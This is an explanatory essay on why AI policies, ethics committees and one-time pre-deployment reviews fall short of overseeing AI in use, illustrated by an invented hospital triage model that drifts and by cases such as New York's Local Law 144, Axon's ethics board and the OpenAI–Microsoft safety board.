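# Why policies, ethics committees and one-time risk reviews are not enough to oversee AI in use

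## What do AI policies, ethics committees and pre-deployment reviews each do?

Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence usually govern it with some mix of three instruments. A *policy document* sets out the organisation's principles, rules or commitments for building or using AI. An *ethics committee* is a standing group, inside or outside the organisation, that advises on or decides the AI cases people bring to it. A *pre-deployment review* assesses one system's risks once, before the system goes into use, and ends in approval, conditional approval or refusal. The names vary; for example, hospitals have algorithm committees, banks have model risk officers, and AI companies publish safety frameworks.

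Written policy seems to be the most common of the three. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Thirteen described a written policy or protocol, eight described a review board, and every organisation with a board also had a policy. The sample is small and leans towards people who already care about the subject, so the proportions are a poor guide to organisations in general. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 AI developers that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

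| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | Whom it binds | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Law, the organisation's values, past incidents | Rules and commitments for many systems | Staff, and suppliers whose contracts repeat the rules | When someone revises or withdraws it |
| Ethics committee | A case, with its forms and documents | Advice or a decision on that case | The team that brought the case, if the committee has the power to decide | For each case, at the decision |
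| Pre-deployment review | One version of a system, test data, an intended use | A report, with approval, conditions or refusal | The team that wants to launch, and later users as far as the conditions reach | At approval or refusal |

Policies and boards can have less force in practice than the fourth column suggests. Two of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed called their policies informal and not binding, and three of the eight boards had no power to make decisions.

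### A triage model from proposal to second year

An invented case shows how policies, ethics committees and pre-deployment reviews fit together. A hospital wants a model for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The model resembles a real tool that *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied in three American emergency departments. The real tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the chance that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. It converts these estimates into a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds and may overrule it. The level matters because low-urgency patients often go to a separate fast track. After the three departments adopted the tool, the share of patients at levels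 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%.

In the invented hospital, the head of the emergency department proposes in January to buy such a model from a vendor. The policy document immediately applies three rules to the proposal: a clinician makes the final decision about every patient, suppliers may not reuse patient data without permission, and every clinical AI tool goes to the AI committee before purchase. The first rule determines how the tool will work, and the second is written into the contract.

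The committee works much like the one at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) gives an insider's account of that committee. At UW Health, the person who wants a model fills in the first part of an intake form. The committee considers the proposed use, then commissions a sub-committee with the expertise to complete the rest of the form. In the invented case, the members worry about patients who speak little English, because nurses may record these patients' complaints in fewer words. They ask for a separate check on that group and restrict the model to adults.

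The next step is the review, which is mainly *validation*, a check by people independent of the builders that the model does what it is meant to do. The hospital's own analysts run the model on the previous year's visits and compare its ratings with what happened to the patients. They also run it on live cases before staff act on its output, a step that Duke Health uses and that *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* calls silent evaluation. The model gave a rating of level 1 or 2 to 94% of the patients who went on to need intensive care within a day. The reviewers approve version 1.0 for adults in this department.

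The model goes live in September and rates about 60,000 patients in its first year. No committee member or reviewer is involved in any of those ratings. The policy affects them only through the nurse, who makes the final decision. On a busy night, that may give patients little protection. As *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out, a nominal human check is not enough when clinicians cannot reliably spot errors, lack the time to question the output, or face too many recommendations.

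In the second year, a nursing home opens nearby and the hospital receives more very old patients, some of whom have serious infections but no fever. The hospital also replaces its bedside monitors, after which oxygen readings sometimes fail to reach the model. Then the vendor installs version 2.0 in a routine overnight update. By spring, the model puts only 86% of the patients who later need intensive care at level 1 or 2. Some nurses suspect that something is wrong and tell the IT help desk, which cannot withdraw the model. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* describes the same weakness in hospitals without structured oversight, where what users notice may never reach anyone with the authority to change the system.

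The model now misses more very sick people than it did at approval, and no one is responsible for checking, although nobody has broken a rule. Nurses still make the final decision, as the policy requires. The committee has no case to consider because no one has brought one. The reviewers were right about version 1.0 and the patients they tested it on.

A committee can monitor AI after deployment, so this hospital may simply have a poor one. At UW Health, the sub-committees keep meeting after a model goes live, at a frequency suited to its use. When Liao and colleagues wrote, their framework had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one model that performed too poorly to reach patient care. One of the retired models predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. It was no longer needed once the department grew busier and raised its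 regular staffing. But Liao and colleagues concede that the committee may not notice AI embedded in a broader product, and following measurements and withdrawing models is different work from ruling on cases.

### A judgement at one time and a control that stays in force

A judgement answers a question at a particular time, such as whether a model is good enough for these patients, and can become outdated even if it was correct. A control, by contrast, operates every time the situation arises, whether or not anyone remembers the reasons for it. In the triage case, the committee made a judgement when it decided to restrict the model to adults. A software setting that prevents the model from rating anyone under 18 is a control that enforces that decision. Without the setting, the restriction depends on the memory of whoever is on shift. A policy document falls between the two because it stays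 in force for years but prevents nothing until a person or a mechanism applies it.

Meeting more often would not let a committee do the work of a control, because at 60,000 patients a year the model produces a rating about every nine minutes, day and night. *A Multidisciplinary Model for Risk Management and Detection of Ageist Bias* calls it "clinically unworkable" to have an ethics and legal committee review routine outputs, and for that reason separates real-time safeguards from periodic governance. Controls also depend on judgements, because somebody has to decide that 18 is the right age.

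*Continuous oversight* means monitoring a system in use, with the authority and means to change or stop it. *Monitoring* is repeated or constant measurement after the system goes into use. (The US standards agency NIST uses the word more broadly, to include any type of measurement; see Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.) In the hospital, an analyst would calculate each month what share of intensive-care patients the model had placed at level 1 or 2. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes the developer, here the vendor, responsible for tracking drift and system stability, and the hospital responsible for checking that the tool is safe in clinical work.

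*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers. The nursing home's residents changed the inputs. If the hospital opened a day ward and stopped admitting people with mild chest pain, the right prediction for the same inputs would change. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), from the US regulator of medical devices, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure among the causes of drift, all of which can happen without any change to the model's code.

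A *threshold* is a value of a monitored measure, fixed in advance, at which someone must act. The hospital might set it at 90%, so that a monthly figure of 86% requires the department's clinical lead to respond within a day. The model's own cut-offs, which turn a probability into a triage level, are not thresholds in this sense because they don't require anyone to respond. Many organisations track measures without setting a value at which someone must act. Practitioners at the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on complained that it was often unclear what anyone should do once monitoring had found an anomaly.

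To respond, the clinical lead needs an *operational control*, a working mechanism that limits, alters or stops a live system. The lead could switch off recommendations for patients over 75, require a second nurse to approve every level 4 or 5, or shut the tool down. Another option is *rollback*, the return of a live system to an earlier version. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that hospitals plan for rollback before they deploy a high-risk tool. A hospital cannot return to version 1.0 if it has not kept that version or has no contractual right to run it. Rollback would undo whatever the update broke, but it would solve only part of this hospital's problem, because the reviewers never tested version 1.0 on the nursing home's residents either.

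The hospital needs a fresh judgement for that, and a way to make sure it happens. A *re-review trigger* is a change or event named in advance that reopens an earlier approval. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests version changes, altered input pipelines, new devices, population shifts and redesigned workflows. That list covers all of the hospital's second-year troubles. If the approval had named them as triggers, the overnight update would have waited for a reviewer.

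Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define the last term, *internal deployment*, as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Suppose the vendor's engineers used version 2.0 to sort training records for months before the hospital received it. The hospital's policy, committee and review would have covered none of that period. This hardly matters for a triage tool, but it matters more for the most capable general models, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

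### Why organisations adopted these instruments

Pre-deployment review resembles product approval. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares it to crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that published the paper, thinks the analogy is sound where the main danger comes from customers' use of the product, but argues that powerful models can also cause harm before release. The analogy is also limited because an AI model can change after it passes review, as the triage model did between March and December, while a toy stays the same after its choking test. Kwon and Casper attribute gaps in current AI law to assumptions that legislators borrowed from product regulation, including the assumption that development ends before deployment begins.

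Ethics committees resemble the boards that approve research on human subjects. Hospitals and universities already had such boards, and some writers proposed that they review AI as well. None of the practitioners whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed thought these boards were sufficient. The boards review research, data projects are often exempt, and they were not designed for the long-term monitoring that deployed systems require. Banks provided another precedent by combining independent validation of financial models with controls that continue after approval.

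Familiarity probably helped too. Ten of the 17 interviewees named a fit with existing institutional bodies or methods as a condition of success, more than named any other condition. A document, a monthly meeting and a sign-off before launch all fit the way large organisations already run projects, whereas a person who can switch off a popular tool while it is in use is harder to add.

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), it recommends governance committees, validation on local patients before use, and continuous monitoring afterwards. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, describes the guidance as non-binding. Hospitals still have to work out many of the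 details.

### Necessary or useful, but not sufficient

The claim to test is that policy documents, ethics committees and pre-deployment reviews are necessary or useful for overseeing AI in use, but not sufficient. The case for necessity is strongest for the review, because monitoring finds a fault only after the system has begun to act on people, and some releases are irreversible. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download. Review also provides a baseline for monitoring. Without the 94% from the review, the analyst who found 86% in spring would not have known that it was a decline. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a process in which test results go into an audit report, the approved thresholds are used to configure monitoring, and incidents or material changes send the system back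 for re-evaluation.

The strongest claim one can defend about policies and committees may be that they are useful, not that they are necessary. A hospital could conceivably run a well-monitored model without an ethics committee, although someone would still have to decide which failures count.

Leading critics of one-time review accept most of this. METR calls pre-deployment testing "likely a necessary measure" and says it does not want laboratories to stop. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) accepts that such testing catches certain kinds of failure, but says it cannot fully anticipate a system's behaviour in complex settings. The disagreement is about where additional effort should go, and METR favours the measures that developers have neglected.

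The claim that these measures are not sufficient could still turn out to be wrong or overstated. If tests predicted live behaviour well, and if systems and their surroundings changed little after approval, a careful review would provide most of the oversight needed. Continuous oversight might also prove too weak to add much. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and seven of the 17 practitioners in the interview study said their organisations struggle with ongoing monitoring.

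## How far do written AI policies change what organisations do?

The invented hospital's policy document had some effect because its rules were specific. Many AI policies are much more general, stating for example that a company's systems will be fair or respect human dignity. By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published statements of this kind. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that they would change little without institutions to back them.

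### Principles in medicine and in AI development

Reviewers had noticed that AI principles were converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. The resemblance gave the AI principles some credibility, because medical ethics is the best-studied branch of applied ethics. Mittelstadt thinks AI developers have not earned that credibility. He argues that principles work in medicine, to the extent that they do, because medicine has shared aims, professional norms, tested methods for applying principles, and ways of holding people to account, and that AI development lacks all of these.

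Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of improving the patient's health, and professional codes and regulation add a *fiduciary duty* to put the patient's interests first. AI companies and their staff owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders, and AI development has no equivalent of the patient, whose interests are protected in this way. Privacy can therefore end up competing with revenue. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals also have to balance their books, but says that strict regulation limits what they can do to patients for money. His point fits the companies that build AI better than the organisations that use it. A triage nurse owes a patient the same duty whether or not a model has suggested a triage level, but the vendor that installs version 2.0 of the model overnight owes the patient no such duty.

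Medicine also has a long record of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and now gives detailed guidance on many practices. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never see the people their choices affect. Principles that have to suit all of them end up abstract. Philosophers also call words like "fairness" essentially contested, meaning that people can sincerely hold conflicting views of what fairness requires. People who agree on the word can therefore fail to notice that they disagree about its meaning until somebody has to build something.

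Medicine's own history weakens the comparison, however. Doctors had sworn the Hippocratic Oath for centuries before the Nazi atrocities that led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and before the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, which led to the Belmont Report of 1978. This may suggest that AI is at an early stage and not different in kind, but it would also mean that good norms take decades to develop and that people die in the meantime.

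The third difference is that medicine has established ways to turn a principle into a decision. Clinicians usually follow their hospital's policies and the precedents from similar cases, rather than reasoning directly from a principle such as "autonomy". Committees and professional boards have revised these policies and precedents over many years. In AI, somebody has to turn the principle into a norm and the norm into a technical requirement. Each step needs justification, because people who agree on the principle may disagree about the requirement. Mittelstadt knew of methods for translating principles into requirements, but researchers had tried them mainly in universities. Most bring values and affected people into the design process without showing whether the finished product reflects them.

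This part of the argument is the most dated, because many organisations now have something more concrete than principles, such as UW Health's intake form or AI developers' safety frameworks. But Mittelstadt asked for *proven* methods, and Rao and colleagues found that even monitoring still lacks trusted standards.

Mittelstadt compares the accountability of software developers with that of doctors. A doctor who behaves badly can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise. Most countries do not license software developers, so the most a professional body can do is expel a member, who can go on working. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, on unethical behaviour at work. It found that having a code of conduct had no discernible effect unless the organisation had embedded the code in its culture and actively enforced it.

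Principles still have some value, and Mittelstadt does not claim otherwise. He recommends binding accountability structures, independent audits and licences for the developers of high-risk systems, all of which would need written standards. His argument also applies more to principles than to policies in general. A rule that suppliers may not reuse patient data is specific, and people can apply it without a theory of dignity. But it is unclear what happens to a supplier who ignores it.

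### Whether reading a code changes decisions

If a code of ethics works by informing people's consciences, reading it should change some of their decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing.

The participants were 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code of ethics was the backbone, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions or "unsure".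 The dilemmas covered topics such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers, and most came from problems programmers had posted online.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had just seen the code, 21 were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

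The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence against codes. With only about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a modest effect, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. In one about taking company data home, 32 of the 34 students in the comparison group already gave the cautious answer. The comparison group had also been told that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a vaguer assurance rather than with no mention of ethics. Participants were predicting their own behaviour at an imaginary company that could not dismiss them. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no significant effect.

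I think the fair reading is a narrow one.

Giving people a code with no penalty for breaking it probably has little effect, which fits the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites. The experiment did not test a code that an employer enforces.

The nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen story afterwards did answer differently, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software. The study had not assigned them to know the story, so they may have differed from their classmates in other ways too. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble well-known scandals might influence them where a code of ethics does not.

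### What large companies report about their own policies

In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that companies' processes and controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% of the 202 respondents, all senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars, said their company had a formal AI governance policy. Yet 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in their systems. Among the 91% whose companies were testing or using agents, roughly half had not updated their governance to cover them. More than a third (36%) reported an AI incident with material negative effects.

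In the same survey, 47% of the decision-makers said they knew that their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*).

Self-reports are better evidence for some of these figures than for others. Executives have little reason to invent an embarrassing admission, and they may not hear about every shortcut, so the true share of companies that have bypassed governance could well be higher than 47%. But a company that did so once counts the same as one that does it every month. The detection figure is harder to interpret, because executives who did not report a blind spot may still have agents they have not noticed.

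The survey cannot show whether policies work. If 98% of 202 companies have one, only about four do not, which is too few for a comparison. Bypassing might be even more common without a policy. EY also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells risk consulting and assurance. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the results for the firm, and McLain is deputy leader for AI in its assurance business in the Americas.

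Other surveys have similar findings and similar weaknesses. In March, EY (2026) reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, based on a poll of technology executives. Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 senior business leaders and found that 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. That 78% could include leaders who thought a pass very likely, since "full confidence" is a demanding standard.

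One of EY's findings is more encouraging. Of the companies that put deployments through formal assurance review, a structured check on a system and its controls, 92% found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews went on to change deployment decisions. A "problem" could be anything from a missing form to a dangerous fault, companies may send their riskiest projects for review, and EY sells this kind of work. Even so, a process that regularly changes decisions is more than a formality. Neely suggests that executives ask when a review last changed a deployment decision at their company, and treats the answer "never" as a sign that nobody has tested the policy.

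### Public promises and published audits

When a company publishes its commitments, outsiders can check its conduct against them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in areas such as safety testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies' public conduct against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores depend on disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose this would also have scored zero. Companies can also rewrite their own commitments, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

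New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and effective from 2023, made disclosure compulsory for one use of AI. It covers automated employment decision tools, software that uses statistics or machine learning to classify or recommend people for jobs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has undergone a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

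An independent auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each race and gender category. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this as the category's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured category. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law therefore gave "fairness" a meaning that an auditor can measure, which Mittelstadt found missing from statements of principle.

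But the conditions do not include a passing score. An employer whose ratio for women is 0.75 has met this duty once it has published the audit and given the notices, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The audit also uses historical data, so if a tool began to treat one group worse a month after its audit, the employer could go on using it for most of a year before the next one. Embarrassment over a published audit might push an employer to act sooner, but that depends on the employer publishing it.

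Few employers seem to have posted the required audits and notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with posted audits (about 5%) and 13 with posted notices (about 3%). The rate of compliance cannot be calculated from these figures, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law, does not use such a tool, or has concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 116. They describe extensive difficulties in the search.

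New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In a December 2025 report, he called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Across 32 companies, his team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

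According to the comptroller's announcement, republished by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, so the city was relying on employers to reveal the information it needed to catch them. These were the first two years of a new kind of law, and in 13 recommendations the comptroller urged the department to look for breaches itself. A more active agency might get much better results from the same law.

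### When a policy binds

Defenders of written policies can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that nobody can find a breach without a rule. An AI agent is "unauthorised" only if a policy sets out who may authorise agents. The comptroller's team could count 17 potential breaches because the law specifies what employers must publish. Monitoring needs rules too, because an analyst who measures a live system must have something to compare the result with.

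The triage model shows how a policy can supply that standard. If the hospital's policy says only that the model must be fair, an analyst cannot measure whether it is. The hospital could instead define fairness as the model being no worse at spotting serious illness in patients who speak little English than in other patients. Each quarter, the analyst could then compare the share of intensive-care patients in each group whom the model had placed at level 1 or 2. The policy could require the clinical lead to respond if the gap reaches five percentage points. Someone might reasonably object that equal waiting times matter more, but a written definition at least gives them something specific to dispute.

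A usable standard still needs funding and enforcement. Mittelstadt points out that consulting affected people, placing an ethicist with the developers and resolving disputes all take time, and that companies may drop this work when it conflicts with commercial aims. The hospital's quarterly comparison will not happen unless someone pays for the analyst's hours. EY's figure on bypassing suggests a related problem with deadlines. Managers usually have to explain a late launch but may never have to explain a skipped review. The company could enforce the review requirement by making the release system refuse any version without a recorded approval.

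Law can add penalties, as the EU AI Act does for some uses of AI. Local Law 144 also carried civil penalties, but they were of little use against breaches the city did not find. A contract may sometimes be easier to enforce than a statute. If the triage vendor reuses patient data, the hospital can withhold payment or sue without waiting for a regulator, provided the contract also gives it the right to inspect how the vendor uses the data.

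## What can an ethics committee see, and what can it stop?

Written rules don't settle every case, and many organisations leave the hard ones to an ethics committee. What the committee can do about them depends on which cases reach it, what information its members get, how often they meet, whether their decisions bind anyone, and who can overrule or dissolve it. A weakness in one of these can cancel out strength in the others. For example, well-informed members with a veto are of little use if nobody tells them about a launch.

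### Which cases arrive, and with what information

Most committees wait for someone to bring them a case, usually a member of the team that wants to launch. The team may think its change is too small to mention, and it may also be under pressure to meet a deadline. In principle, a rule that automatically sends certain cases to the committee means the team no longer decides whether to report them.

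OpenAI and Microsoft had such a rule. Microsoft's account of its own safety practices describes a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the two companies set up in 2021. They agreed on capability levels at which a model had to be reviewed before its first release or later deployment. Microsoft reports that the process covered several leading models, including GPT-4.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance division that April, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that he had been told Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a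 wider release.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed all this when the newspaper asked. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, so it does not settle the matter on its own. Fortune (2023) had already reported that people in India appeared to have used the chatbot months before its odd behaviour made the front page of the New York Times. This is evidence that a test took place, but it does not establish which model was used. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, about the attempt by OpenAI's directors to remove him as chief executive in 2023, states as fact that GPT-4 was tested without approval and adds that Altman did not tell the directors about the test.

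If Kokotajlo is right, the safety board failed because its rule depended on somebody submitting the model, and its members had no independent way to see what Microsoft was running. They learned about the test from complaints, after the model had reached the public.

OpenAI's directors seem to have had a similar problem one level up. According to the same account, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. People who supervise a committee often rely for information on the executives the committee is supposed to check.

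Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a further allegation when she testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), she said Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but Musk's case was about the company's turn away from its nonprofit mission, so the verdict did not settle whether Murati's account was accurate. In 2024, OpenAI had replied in general terms to Kokotajlo and other critics, saying it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

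If a release system requires a recorded approval, an executive's assurance about the lawyers would not matter. But a test on a partner company's computers might well fall outside that system.

Even an honest submission can miss later changes. The committee could not have learned from the hypothetical hospital's intake form about a nursing home that had not opened yet.

### How often the members meet

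Suppose a committee meets once a month and decides five cases at each meeting, or 60 a year. Suppose also that the organisation runs 200 AI systems, each with six material changes a year, such as a new version, a new data source or a new group of users. The committee can then hear 60 of the 1,200 changes, or one in twenty.

More frequent or longer meetings wouldn't close a gap of this size. If the members met weekly and worked at the same pace, they would hear 260 cases, a little over a fifth of the total. To hear every case at monthly meetings, they would need to take 100 at a time, which would take 50 hours at half an hour each. These figures are invented, and an organisation with ten systems might have no difficulty. But the number of changes grows with the number of systems, while the hours senior people can give to a committee hardly grow.

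Even a committee with enough capacity can review an update too late. The vendor in the triage case updated the model overnight. If the hospital's committee had put every update on the agenda of its next monthly meeting, the new version would have rated patients for about two weeks, on average, before the committee discussed it. The hospital could instead hold each update back until the meeting, which is safer if the new version is worse but more dangerous if it fixes a fault.

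Meta responded to the volume problem by handing most of the work to software. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks in new features. Human reviewers had previously done much of this work. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, immediately receive a decision and a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed that the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

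Staff carried out these reviews, not an ethics committee, but both face the same problem of volume. An automated reviewer can handle 1,200 changes as easily as 60 and apply the same requirements to each. It doesn't solve the first problem, because it still relies on a questionnaire filled in by the product team, which has a deadline to meet. It is hard to tell from outside whether Meta's plan made its products less safe, and some of the human reviews it replaced may have added little.

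### Whether anyone has to obey

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had one of the better-regarded ethics boards in the technology industry. Its twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board was advisory, but for several years the company often followed its advice. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), published by the Policing Project at New York University, nine of them listed what they thought they had achieved: Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrawn a tool for collecting social media data.

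The board then spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. The version it voted on was a narrow pilot study in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the members voted 8–4 against the pilot. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

That month a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, to be activated with the help of AI surveillance. *ION Takeaways*, a later report by the members who resigned, notes that the board had never evaluated this use. In *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup that he had "begged"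 Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said he had wanted to start a public conversation about a possible way to save lives, according to MPR News's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He called it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. In a longer statement that Government Fleet carried, he acknowledged that Axon had moved quickly and described the school drone as "an idea, not a product".

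An 8–4 vote did not stop Axon's announcement, but a pause followed within hours of nine resignations and the public criticism around them. Advisory members have one strong power, the threat of leaving in public. They can use it only once, and it works best on a company that cares about its reputation with the people watching. When the members resigned, Axon also lost the people who knew most about the risks.

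A binding vote would have helped with the pilot study, but it might have done nothing about the school drone, because that proposal never came to a vote. This is a reason to be careful with the advice that a committee simply needs more authority. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, bluntly states the usual view in TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?*, that a committee unable to influence or stop deployment is "ethics theater". Axon's board influenced deployment for years without any formal power to stop it, but in June 2022 it had no guarantee that the company would consult it.

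### Who can overrule or dissolve it

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council's eight members included an economist, a philosopher and a former diplomat. Kent Walker, then Google's head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) that the council would meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report on the discussions.

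Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In the first week, Time reported, one member had declined the invitation and Google's own staff had petitioned against another. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, the dispute centred on Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google said the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

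Google chose the council's members, set its agenda and number of meetings, and could end it by adding a note to a web page. A council on those terms can help a company that wants advice, but outsiders have no reason to count on it. There is little reason to think Google closed the council to escape criticism of its products, since the members had barely had time to criticise any. Keeping a panel that many employees rejected might not have worked either.

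Axon's board did not continue after the resignations either. In September 2022 the company introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon describes the new council as independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it and that the company had not published the council's reports or operating principles. The old board's reports were no longer on the company's website. By April 2023 Axon was again describing less-lethal robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It also said it was still exploring the idea of an armed drone but had none for sale.

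The decision on facial recognition lasted longer, from 2019 until December 2025, when a pilot of the technology on Axon's body cameras began in Edmonton, Canada. Friedman told the Associated Press (via the Daily Herald) that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith called the pilot early-stage field research, not a product launch. He wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready.

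Smith has a point, because a refusal can go out of date just as an approval can. If facial recognition became much more accurate in six years, the old advice needed reviewing. But by 2025 the people who had given that advice no longer had any part in the decision. If the refusal had included a trigger for re-review, such as a set error rate across different groups of people, the company could have reopened the question without deciding alone when to do so.

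### Committees with something to withhold

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review looks at proposals for AI research projects. Researchers who apply to a large university funding programme cannot receive the money until they have completed the review. They write a statement about the risks their work poses to society and how they plan to reduce them. A panel of scholars from several fields then responds and may ask for changes.

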